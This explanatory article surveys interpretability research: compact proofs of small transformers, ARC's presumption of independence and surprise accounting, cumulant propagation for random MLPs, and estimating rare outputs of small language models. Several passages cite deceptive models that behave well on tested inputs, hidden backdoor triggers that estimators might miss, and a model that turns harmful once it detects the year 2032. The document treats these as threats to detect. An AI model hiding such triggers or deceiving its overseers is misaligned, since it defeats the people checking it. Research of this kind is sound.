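Brute force soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 percent for these networks and ran in under two minutes.

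### How understanding helps

In one of the sub-cubic proofs, the program has to find the smallest value of a sum. Suppose the two terms are 2 and 9 when the largest number is 10, and 9 and 2 when it is 50. The sum is 11 either way. A program that minimizes each term separately gets 2 + 2 = 4, as if the largest number were 10 and 50 at once. Someone who knows that one term depends almost entirely on the largest number can move most of it into the other term before minimizing, which brings the result close to 11. Without this trick, the proof guarantees only 34.9 percent instead of 70.2 percent, for about the same computation.

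Gross and colleagues also estimated how many values each proof leaves unexplained, which must be checked by computation. The number fell from about a billion for brute force to about 16,000 for the cubic proof and 4,000 to 8,000 for the shorter ones. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention scores followed the simple pattern more closely. Both results support the idea that a short proof with a tight bound requires a faithful explanation, though the evidence comes from one very simple task.

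### How small errors add up

Any simplification leaves something out, and a proof has to assume that the omitted parts do as much harm as possible. Wang and colleagues replaced the parts outside their circuit with average activations, and Gao and colleagues did much the same, whereas a proof in effect replaces those parts with the worst possible values.

Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which changes a score by 0.01 up or down. If their directions are unrelated, most of them cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. But unless a proof can rule out the case where they all point the same way, it has to allow for a total of 1. With 10,000 such effects, the typical total is about 1 and the worst case is 100.

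This happened with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several weight matrices. The main pattern in the scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so an approximation that keeps only the main pattern is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound vacuous. Multiplying the matrices would show that the errors mostly cancel, but that is the computation the shorter proof was meant to avoid.

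Superposition should cause similar trouble, because a proof would have to show that the features' directions are almost perpendicular. Gross told Filan that the obvious way to do this is to compare every pair. For 10,000 features, that is about 50 million comparisons.

### Testing explanations with proofs

Gross first aimed to prove things about networks, and later to measure how well people understand them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity, however people arrived at it.

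Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to examine a disagreement between two earlier teams about how certain networks combine reorderings. The networks receive two ways of reordering five objects and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful accuracy bound from either team's published explanation, so they looked for structure that both teams had missed.

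Their program uses the new explanation to build an idealized version of the network. It calculates how far the right answer's score leads the others in that version, then calculates an upper bound on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the right answer leads by 5 and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. Because of a symmetry in the explanation, the lead is the same for every input, so the program has to calculate it only once.

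The program took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks, but the bound was zero for roughly half of them. The researchers inspected these failures and found that many of the networks didn't fit the explanation. The more usual tests, in which researchers change a network's internals, were less informative because they gave similar results even for a network that could not have worked as one of the earlier explanations claimed. Wu and colleagues add that a bound that guarantees nothing is weak evidence against an explanation, because someone may have turned the explanation into a proof inefficiently.

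The transformer that Gross and colleagues studied had no MLPs, which are harder to compress. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to a network with one MLP. The network adds two numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11. They found that the MLP approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. Using standard mathematical methods for bounding the error of such an approximation, they could bound the MLP's error in time proportional to its number of weights, without trying every pair of numbers.

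### Proofs that nobody writes by hand

In all these cases, people had to find the mechanism and write a proof for it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. Once people have a general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof, they can apply it to any network they can train a crosscoder on. Training the crosscoder may take a lot of computation, but Gross counts only the time needed to check the proof.

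The proof follows the crosscoder's possible error through the network. If e is the largest possible error at one layer, the largest possible error at the next is

K · e + t

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and t is the new error from treating features as if they didn't interact. If K is 3 and t is 0.1, an error of 0.1 can grow to 0.4, then 1.3, then 4.0. In a language model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but only vacuous ones for the whole model.

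Other researchers have applied proofs to the tools of interpretability. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated how far a dictionary's output can be from the real activations when the input is reworded. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym could change about 9 of the 20 strongest features, averaged over the layers. Retraining one GPT-2 dictionary to address this reduced the largest possible reconstruction error by about 90 percent, but they could still prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive rewording. Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21 percent of the single-synonym replacements. The method also handles only one layer at a time, because current verification programs can't process the whole model.

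*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to circuits in image models. Its algorithms find circuits that provably agree with the full network across a continuous range of inputs, whereas researchers usually test a circuit only on sampled inputs.

### Independent until shown otherwise

ARC, which funded Gross and colleagues' project, sees the loose bounds as a sign that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A heuristic explanation estimates the effect of whatever it leaves out instead of assuming the worst. ARC tried one on the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

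The main rule for such estimates is the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If X and Y are two quantities and E[X] means the average of X, the default estimate is

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y]

This estimate is exact when X and Y are uncorrelated. The rule is to start from it and revise it when someone gives a reason to think X and Y are related. Suppose two neurons each output 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. The default estimate for the average of their product is 1/4. If someone then shows they always output 1 on the same inputs, the estimate becomes 1/2.

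Christiano and colleagues illustrate the rule with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near 10,000, about one number in 9.2 is prime. If x being prime were independent of x + 2 being prime, both would be prime for about one x in 85. But almost all primes are odd, and if x is odd then so is x + 2, which makes x + 2 more likely to be prime. After all known corrections, the estimate is about 30 percent higher, or one in 64. Nobody has proved that this estimate stays accurate as the numbers grow.

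The same rule can also be badly wrong. It gives the same first estimate for x and x + 1, which implies that there are infinitely many such pairs of primes. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The estimate was wrong because it didn't account for this connection between the numbers, and nothing in the calculation revealed the error.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and outputs a best guess of the quantity. A heuristic estimator always gives an answer and may change it after each new argument, whereas a proof checker can remain undecided until it receives a valid proof, which is then final. A new argument can make the estimator's guess worse. For example, if a total consists of 10 and −10, the default guess of 0 is correct, and an argument that reveals only the 10 moves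 the guess away from 0.

They listed six properties a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates. They knew of no estimator with all six properties and left finding a good one as an open problem. ARC's later work on estimating a network's average output, including a method called cumulant propagation, addresses narrower versions of this problem.

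### Counting surprise

A proof has a length and a bound, and it isn't obvious how much of one is worth giving up for the other. ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation with a single number, using a method it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit. The surprise of the explanation counts how many things had to be a certain way for no apparent reason. The remaining surprise depends on how unlikely the observed behavior still is given the explanation. A good explanation makes the sum of these two small.

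ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each either TRUE or FALSE. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs. It has two halves with the same layout, and an OR gate combines their results.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
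| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, or one bit, for a total of 256 bits. An OR gate outputs FALSE only if both inputs are FALSE. If the inputs are independent and each is FALSE half the time, this happens with probability 1/4, so TRUE has probability 3/4. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits. Noticing that the gate is an OR instead of an AND adds one bit.

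The pattern of NOT gates is a reason to revise the assumption of independence, because it implies that the two halves tend to disagree, with a correlation of −0.125. This lowers the probability that both are FALSE from 0.25 to about 0.219, so the probability of TRUE rises to about 0.781. The pattern involves 15 pairs of gate inputs and requires 15 more bits, which almost cancels the improvement.

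The last explanation matches the seven gates in one half with the seven in the other, which takes another seven bits. Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this means one half always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of them is always TRUE and no surprise remains. In this case the best explanation is also a proof. For a circuit that scrambles its inputs like a cryptographic hash function, ARC expects that nobody could do better than treating the outputs as random.

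The number of bits an explanation takes depends on what someone considers typical beforehand. The OR gate takes one bit only if AND and OR were assumed to be equally likely, and ARC has not settled how to choose such assumptions for a real network. The totals are therefore most useful for comparing explanations under the same assumptions.

### Proofs for large networks

Gross is more hopeful about proofs than ARC is. In the interview with Filan, he said he hadn't yet found any fundamental obstacle to scaling them up. He suggested retraining networks to remove noise that has no function, and arranging the remaining features systematically so that a short calculation can bound how much they overlap. This would change the network to suit the proof, much as Gao and colleagues changed their transformers to suit human readers. Gross also sees proofs as a good target for AI systems that do interpretability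 research, because a system can't get credit for a plausible but false explanation.

However, Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why small errors don't build up. Better automated provers would not solve this, because they can't find a short proof if none exists. The theorem also needs an exact definition of success, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer.

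Without proofs, people lose the guarantee that an explanation has not missed something important. ARC hopes to make up for this by searching thoroughly for structure. But a heuristic estimate is most likely to be wrong when the network contains a connection that nobody has found, such as a backdoor. In ARC's example of a catastrophe that requires three one-in-a-million conditions, the estimate was one in 10¹⁸. If an undiscovered connection makes the conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. A proof based only on the three separate probabilities could guarantee only that the probability is at most one in a million, but that bound would be correct.

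## Estimating a random network's average output without running it

ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions. Finding a single case by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, or roughly 32,000 years at a million runs per second. A program that uses the fact that the conditions are independent needs only about three million runs, or three seconds. This gives only a rough estimate, since a one-in-a-million event may happen twice in a million runs or not at all. With a hundred times as many runs, or five minutes, each of the three estimated probabilities would typically be within 10 percent of the true value.

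ARC wants such estimates for training in which one process searches for inputs that make catastrophes more likely while another adjusts the model to make catastrophes less likely. Both processes need a new estimate after every change, so each estimate must take little compute.

### Deducing instead of sampling

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC admits that it has no clear definition of a "mechanistic" estimate, but it gives a working rule that an estimator must never assume unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. The rule applies to parts of a network as well as to the whole. If two neurons are active together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that they usually are. It may choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it draws no conclusions about the others. The rule is useful against deceptive models, which might behave well on every input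 that people test.

ARC illustrates the rule with prime factors. A whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeated factors separately. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 scores +1 and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1. The task is to estimate the average score of all whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion).

Averaging the scores of a million random numbers typically gives an error of about 0.001. The simplest mechanistic estimate is 0. It follows from assuming that the two scores are equally common and that the scores of different numbers are unrelated. Tanaka (1980), in *A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function*, found that the scores up to one billion add up to −25,216, an average of −0.000025. At 2³⁰ the total is still negative, according to Weisstein (2003), and it is no lower than about −43,000, based on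 the low points Borwein, Ferguson and Mossinghoff list in *Sign Changes in Sums of the Liouville Function*. The estimate of 0 is therefore off by at most about 0.00004, a twenty-fifth of the typical sampling error. Sampling would need hundreds of millions of numbers to be as accurate.

A mechanistic estimator can still use the million scores, but it doesn't treat them as representative of the other inputs. If the scores add up to 2,000, the sampler divides by a million and estimates 0.002, while the mechanistic estimator divides by 2³⁰, the total number of inputs, and gets 0.000002.

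A long run of observations can also mislead. Tanaka found that the running total of the scores is never positive from 2 to 906,150,256, but becomes positive at the next number. Borwein and colleagues recount that the mathematician C. B. Haselgrove had already proved in 1958 that the total must become positive somewhere. He proved it by studying the Riemann zeta function, without finding a number where it happens.

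The guess of 0 could have been badly wrong if either assumption had failed. Mathematicians can prove the first. ARC described the second as unproven but noted that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic has since proved with the company's model Claude. The community behind the proof checker Lean certified the proof in November 2026. Strictly, the hypothesis limits the size of the total and doesn't establish full independence. If the scores had turned out to be related, ARC would expect there to be a reason, which someone could give to the estimator as advice.

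### The matching sampling principle

An estimator that always answers 0 would also obey the rule, so ARC requires the estimator to be as accurate as random sampling. Under the matching sampling principle, one estimator has to meet this standard for every network of a given design, but each network can have its own explanation. The user chooses a tolerance, ε, and sampling to that tolerance takes 1/ε² runs.

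| Condition | What the principle requires | If ε is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The explanation is at most proportional in size to the network | The same for every ε |
| Time | The estimator takes at most a fixed multiple of the time for 1/ε² runs | About 10,000 runs |
| Error | The squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output | One ten-thousandth of the variance |
| Method | The estimator is mechanistic | The same for every ε |

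These conditions have a loophole. Someone could work out the network's average output beforehand and write that number down as the "explanation". It would be short and perfectly accurate, but it would explain nothing. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. Someone first fixes the explanation and then draws a context at random, and the estimator has to give the average output for that context. If M(c, x) is the network's output, E is an average and Var is a variance, the condition on the error becomes

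E over c of (estimate − E over x of M(c, x))² ≤ ε² · E over c of Var over x of M(c, x)

A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, so an explanation the size of the network can't list an answer for each one. It has to contain something that helps with contexts nobody has seen. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts, because a context could itself be a complicated program that an explanation written beforehand can't describe.

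ARC believes the principle because a result too unusual to be a coincidence must come from some structure in the network. Suppose a circuit of logic gates has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1. A simple calculation that treats the gates as independent gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. It may arise because several gates use the same input, which makes their outputs related, and an explanation can include this fact.

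Another possibility is that only the first ten inputs matter and the circuit outputs 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations for no deeper reason. The explanation is then just a list of the inputs that matter, and the estimator tries all 1,024 combinations. Its answer is exact, while an average over 10,000 random runs would have a typical error of 0.005.

With time for only 512 runs, the estimator would try 512 combinations and treat the rest as evenly split. Its typical error would be about 0.011, half the error from 512 random runs. Because of cases like this, ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimators can match sampling, though it expects much larger gains for networks with a lot of structure.

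The principle is easier to test on random problems, which have no particular structure to explain. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes estimators that are competitive with sampling on several such problems. One is counting the solutions of random logic puzzles, and another amounts to finding how often a single layer of random ReLU neurons outputs only zeros.

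### A random network as the test case

The most developed result concerns randomly initialized MLPs before training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each. Each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The inputs are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate each output's average over these inputs.

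The estimator has to find a particular network's average output over inputs, which is usually not 0, from that network's weights. Much of the theory of random networks instead fixes an input and averages over the possible weights. That average doesn't help here because it is always 0, as each weight in the last layer is equally likely to be positive or negative. In terms of the matching sampling principle, the random weights are the context, and the explanation is empty.

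### Cumulants and Hermite expansions

Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, which calculates an approximate description of each layer's activations from the description of the layer before, without running the network on any input. Christiano and colleagues first proposed the method in 2022, along with the presumption of independence.

The description consists of numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' average activations. The second-order ones are the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided each neuron's distribution is, as well as relationships among three neurons that covariances don't capture. For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants above second order are zero, so the higher ones measure how far the activations are from Gaussian.

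If κ(X) is the average of X and κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y, then

E[XY] = κ(X) · κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

The presumption of independence estimates the average of a product of two quantities as the product of their averages, and the covariance corrects this estimate. A product of three quantities needs three covariance corrections and one third-order correction. Cumulant propagation starts from independence and adds corrections up to a chosen order, K.

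Each layer has two steps. The first multiplies the inputs by the weights, and exact rules give the cumulants of the result. For example, if X has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and they are uncorrelated, then 3X − Y has variance 9 × 1 + 2 = 11.

The second step applies the non-linear function, which is harder. Wu and colleagues replace the function with a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are polynomials chosen to suit a Gaussian distribution. For an input z with mean 0 and variance 1, the first terms for ReLU are

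ReLU(z) ≈ 0.40 + 0.50 · z + 0.20 · (z² − 1)

This gives the correct value of 2.0 when z is 2, but −0.1 instead of 0 when z is −1. Further terms improve the fit, particularly for the most common values of z. Every term after the first averages to zero over the Gaussian, so the first term, 0.40, is also the average output.

The coefficients also determine how ReLU changes covariances. If two such inputs have covariance c, their covariance after ReLU is about 0.25c + 0.08c², plus smaller terms. The paper's general formula, which covers cumulants of every order, adds up a term for each way of linking the neurons involved through their cumulants.

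### An example with two inputs

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons in its first layer. One neuron receives x₁ + x₂ and the other receives x₁ − x₂. A single neuron in the second layer receives the first neuron's output minus the second's.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Independent Gaussian numbers | Mean 0, variance 1 |
| Sums entering the first layer | Variances add, 1 + 1, and the covariance is 1 − 1 | Mean 0, variance 2, covariance 0 |
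| First-layer outputs | Mean √2 × 0.399, variance 1 − 0.564² | Mean 0.564, variance 0.682 |
| Sum entering the second layer, u | Mean 0.564 − 0.564, variance 0.682 + 0.682 | Mean 0, variance 1.363 |
| Second-layer output, if u is Gaussian | √1.363 × 0.399 | Mean 0.466 |

The first four results are exact, apart from rounding. Adding and subtracting Gaussian numbers gives another Gaussian number, so the mean and variance fully describe the sums entering the first layer. The variance of the first-layer outputs follows because ReLU sets half of the values to zero, which cuts their average square from 2 to 1. If the network ended with a weighted sum of those outputs, we could calculate its average exactly too. Wu and colleagues confirm that their method makes no error on networks with one hidden layer.

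The last row is the first approximate one, because u isn't Gaussian. Both first-layer sums are negative a quarter of the time, which makes u exactly 0, and a Gaussian number is almost never exactly 0. For a network this small, the true average can be calculated with geometry and is 0.399, so the estimate of 0.466 is 17 percent too high. The third-order cumulant of u is zero because u is symmetric around 0, so it doesn't change the estimate. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.442, which is still 11 percent too high.

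Two neurons are a hard case for this method, because the distribution of a sum is closer to a Gaussian when the sum has many terms and none dominates. If the second layer added and subtracted 256 independent numbers like these, treating the sum as Gaussian would cause an error of only about 0.04 percent. The higher cumulants are therefore small in a random network with many neurons per layer, so an estimator can leave most of them out.

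### Which cumulants can be left out

The number of cumulants rises quickly with their order. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 averages, about 33,000 different variances and covariances, 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones. The highest order used, K, therefore determines both how much computation the estimate takes and how accurate it is.

Stopping at order K isn't quite enough, because variances need more terms of the covariance formula than covariances between different neurons do. Two different neurons in a wide random network typically have a correlation of around 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256. At that correlation, the second term in the formula is only 2 percent as large as the first, so dropping it causes little error. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1. If the estimator used only the first term for a variance, it would get 0.25 instead of the correct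 0.34, and widening the network wouldn't reduce the error.

Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once. When K is 2, for example, they calculate each variance from the full ReLU function and use the shortened series only for pairs of different neurons. When K is odd, they also keep one number that summarizes the most important cumulants of the next order. When they removed both adjustments, the error no longer fell as the network got wider.

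### Matching sampling, then beating it

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about the estimator. Random sampling needs about 1/ε² runs for a mean squared error of about ε², and each run takes about n² multiplications per layer. The first theorem is that the basic version of cumulant propagation reaches a mean squared error of at most a constant times ε² in time proportional to

n²/ε²

This matches sampling. The second theorem concerns a version that stores the large tables of cumulants as combinations of smaller ones. When the estimate has to be at least about as accurate as one from n² random runs, this version takes time proportional to

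n/ε²

which is faster than sampling by a factor of the width.

With K = 3, for example, the mean squared error is proportional to 1/n³. Sampling needs about n³ runs, or n⁵ multiplications, to match this, while the faster version needs about n³ multiplications. This is an improvement by a factor of n², but the theorem guarantees only a factor of n because K must be a whole number. Someone who wants slightly more accuracy than K = 2 provides has to use K = 3, even though they need only part of its accuracy.

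Both theorems hold for a fixed number of layers, on average over random weights, as the width grows. They leave out constant factors, so they don't show how wide a network must be before the estimator becomes the better method. They also cover only polynomial activation functions, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to functions such as ReLU with more work.

### Results at width 256

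Wu and colleagues tested the methods on ReLU networks of realistic width. They ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to find its true averages, then compared the methods' errors. They measured compute by the number of arithmetic operations.

At width 256 with four hidden layers, their best versions beat random sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes reaching the same mean squared error with less than a hundredth of the computation. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. Spreading the sampled inputs evenly, a standard improvement on random sampling, gained at most about a factor of 10. The results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh.

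These gains don't always save time in practice. The programs still run faster than sampling on networks with two hidden layers. But ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that they are often slower than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimized them for the hardware. Wu and colleagues found that inefficient Python code took up most of the running time, though it performed only a small share of the operations.

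### Rare events

Wu and colleagues created rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input is above 3. They compared cumulant propagation at K = 3 with 5,695 random runs, which used about the same amount of compute.

Sampling with 5,695 runs fails when the probability is much lower than 1 in 5,695. If an event has a probability of 1 in 570,000, there is only a 1 percent chance that the runs include it. If they include it once, the estimate is 100 times too high. Sampling's typical squared error is therefore larger than that of always answering 0. For events this rare, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30 percent. It was more accurate than all the alternatives for probabilities down to about 1 in 50 million, but for rarer events no method did much better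 than answering 0.

The strongest alternative used random runs to estimate the first three cumulants just before the threshold, then applied the same formulas to the last step. It did better than fitting a Gaussian distribution but worse than cumulant propagation. So the third-order cumulants helped, and calculating them from the weights was more accurate than estimating them from samples.

However, these events are rare only because a roughly bell-shaped quantity seldom gets that high. A hidden trigger in a trained model could make an output likely on a few special inputs while leaving the rest of the distribution almost unchanged. The experiment doesn't test whether the method would detect such a trigger.

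### Training without examples

Since the estimates change smoothly with the weights, they can also guide training. Wu and colleagues took a random network of width 16 as a teacher and trained a student of width 8 to imitate it, a process called distillation. If A is an output of the teacher and B is the matching output of the student, the average squared difference between them is

(E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

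Cumulant propagation estimates every term here, so the student could learn without either network processing any inputs. This method worked slightly less well than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. One likely reason is that the student's weights stop being random as it learns. Another is that errors in the estimate may push every training step in the same direction, while errors from random samples tend to cancel over many steps.

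ARC is interested in this kind of training even if it never takes less compute than ordinary training. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent a dangerous event so rare that no training example includes it. An estimate based on the weights might reveal how the event could happen, and training could then make it less likely.

### Depth, weights and inputs

The method gets worse as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times

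(L/n)^K

and their measurements roughly agree. At K = 3, going from two hidden layers to eight would multiply the error by 64, whereas the error from sampling doesn't grow with depth. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, sampling was already ahead of cumulant propagation at K = 4. In narrow networks the estimates were poor, and adding higher orders could make them worse. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when the depth grows along with the width, or when the width stays fixed and the required accuracy keeps increasing.

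In 2026, ARC started a public contest to improve the estimates, with a prize pool of at least $100,000. It acknowledged that its own methods "break down as the depth grows". The first main phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second used networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep and closed on October 17, 2026. The second phase had the same ratio of depth to width as the four-layer experiments, 1 to 64. The ratio in the first phase was eight times as high, which by the conjectured formula would make the error at K = 3 about 500 times as large.

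Contestants could use any method, including sampling, though AIcrowd expected the best methods to be mechanistic. The published entries aren't enough to tell whether that was right. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that one contestant looked at 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than its own, and almost none of those had a public description.

The other main restrictions are the random weights and the Gaussian inputs. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and this estimator would ignore them. Real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, don't follow a known formula. ARC is willing to learn about them from samples, though this may seem to contradict its rule. It argues that training has shaped a model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing comparable has shaped the inputs. Someone could fit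 a distribution to real inputs and calculate what the model does with it. For a simple case, such as a bell curve with an unknown mean, ARC says this is more accurate than running the model on the same samples.

### Understanding the estimator instead of the network

The four-layer network has 1,024 hidden neurons and about 328,000 weights. A person can use the estimator without knowing what any of them does or reading its intermediate results, such as the millions of third-order cumulants for each layer. Someone looking for meaningful features or circuits would find little, since the network is untrained.

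People do have to understand what quantity the estimator calculates, for which inputs, and why the cumulants it leaves out are small. Wu and colleagues found the two adjustments for repeated neurons by analyzing the error mathematically, not by inspecting networks. Someone who understood only the general idea of cumulant propagation would have built the version whose error doesn't fall as networks get wider.

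This understanding matters most where people can't test the answer. Wu and colleagues could check ordinary averages and fairly rare events against billions of random runs. Nobody can do that for a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so confidence in such an estimate has to come from the argument that the method works. The theorems show that it works on average over random weights, but they allow large errors on a few unusual networks, and someone could choose weights that produce such a network.

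## Explaining trained networks to an algorithm

Training chooses a network's weights, so theorems about random weights don't cover trained networks. An estimator for a trained network may need an explanation that identifies the structure training added. ARC's plan for large networks depends on conjectures about how hard such explanations are to find.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied trained transformers with one, two and four layers. They call their problem low probability estimation. Given a model M, a distribution of inputs D and a test C that returns 1 for the outputs of interest, the task is to estimate

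Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for x drawn from D

when this probability is too small to measure by random sampling. Such an output may never appear in training but still matter later, because a deployed model handles many more inputs or because someone deliberately looks for the ones that cause it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

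The experiments estimated the probability that a model would output a particular next token. Real catastrophes are more complicated, but with single tokens the researchers could measure the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. They picked target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was then limited to roughly 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to be useful. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, in which every token is independent of the others.

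Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target. They draw inputs from a new distribution that makes the target more common, and correct for this by weighting each success by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's original probability and q(x) is its new one. Suppose the new distribution makes certain inputs a million times as likely, and 20 percent of the draws are such inputs and produce the target. Each success counts as one millionth, so the estimate is 0.2 × 10⁻⁶, or one in five million. The simpler method adjusts the probability of each token separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that have an effect only in combination. Wu and Hilton adapted this second method from a technique for finding jailbreaks.

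The remaining methods fit a distribution to the model's activations or output scores and extrapolate from it, so they don't need to find an input that produces the target token. The better of them, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's final activations on n random inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

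For example, suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual on one input in 10,000. A sample of 65,000 inputs would contain six or seven cases of each but probably none of both. The method can still estimate the probability as one in 100 million by multiplying the two rates. But if the two parts tend to be unusual together, the true probability is higher, and no number of samples will correct the estimate.

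### Search did better

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a loss of

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is now the true probability and q is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. These are the averages over the eight distributions.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
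| Bell curve fitted to output scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, each token separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods beat both extrapolation methods at every size. The random walk did best on the largest model, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there. None of the methods was very accurate. By another loss that Wu and Hilton report, the random walk was typically off by a factor of about 5 on the four-layer model, compared with 9 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition and 14 for a constant guess. Giving Quadratic Logit Decomposition many more samples helped only up to a point, which suggests that the remaining error came from the presumption of independence.

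Search can't always find an input that produces a given output, however. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but anyone can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. A model's hidden trigger could be equally hard to find.

Wu and Hilton also prefer extrapolation because developers could use the estimate to make a bad output rarer, by training the model to lower that output's estimated probability. With a search method, this amounts to training on the bad inputs that the search found, which developers already do and call adversarial training. Extrapolation might let them reduce the probability of an output that nobody has managed to produce.

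### A second look at the same test

Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, because their loss is infinite when an estimate is zero and the search methods often returned zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Their own loss stays finite at zero, so it needs no adjustment, and it has a setting for how heavily to penalize underestimates.

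They also tried a new extrapolation method, which moves a collection of artificial activations toward the target in stages. At each stage, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, copies them and varies the copies at random. If a tenth of the activations pass each of seven stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million.

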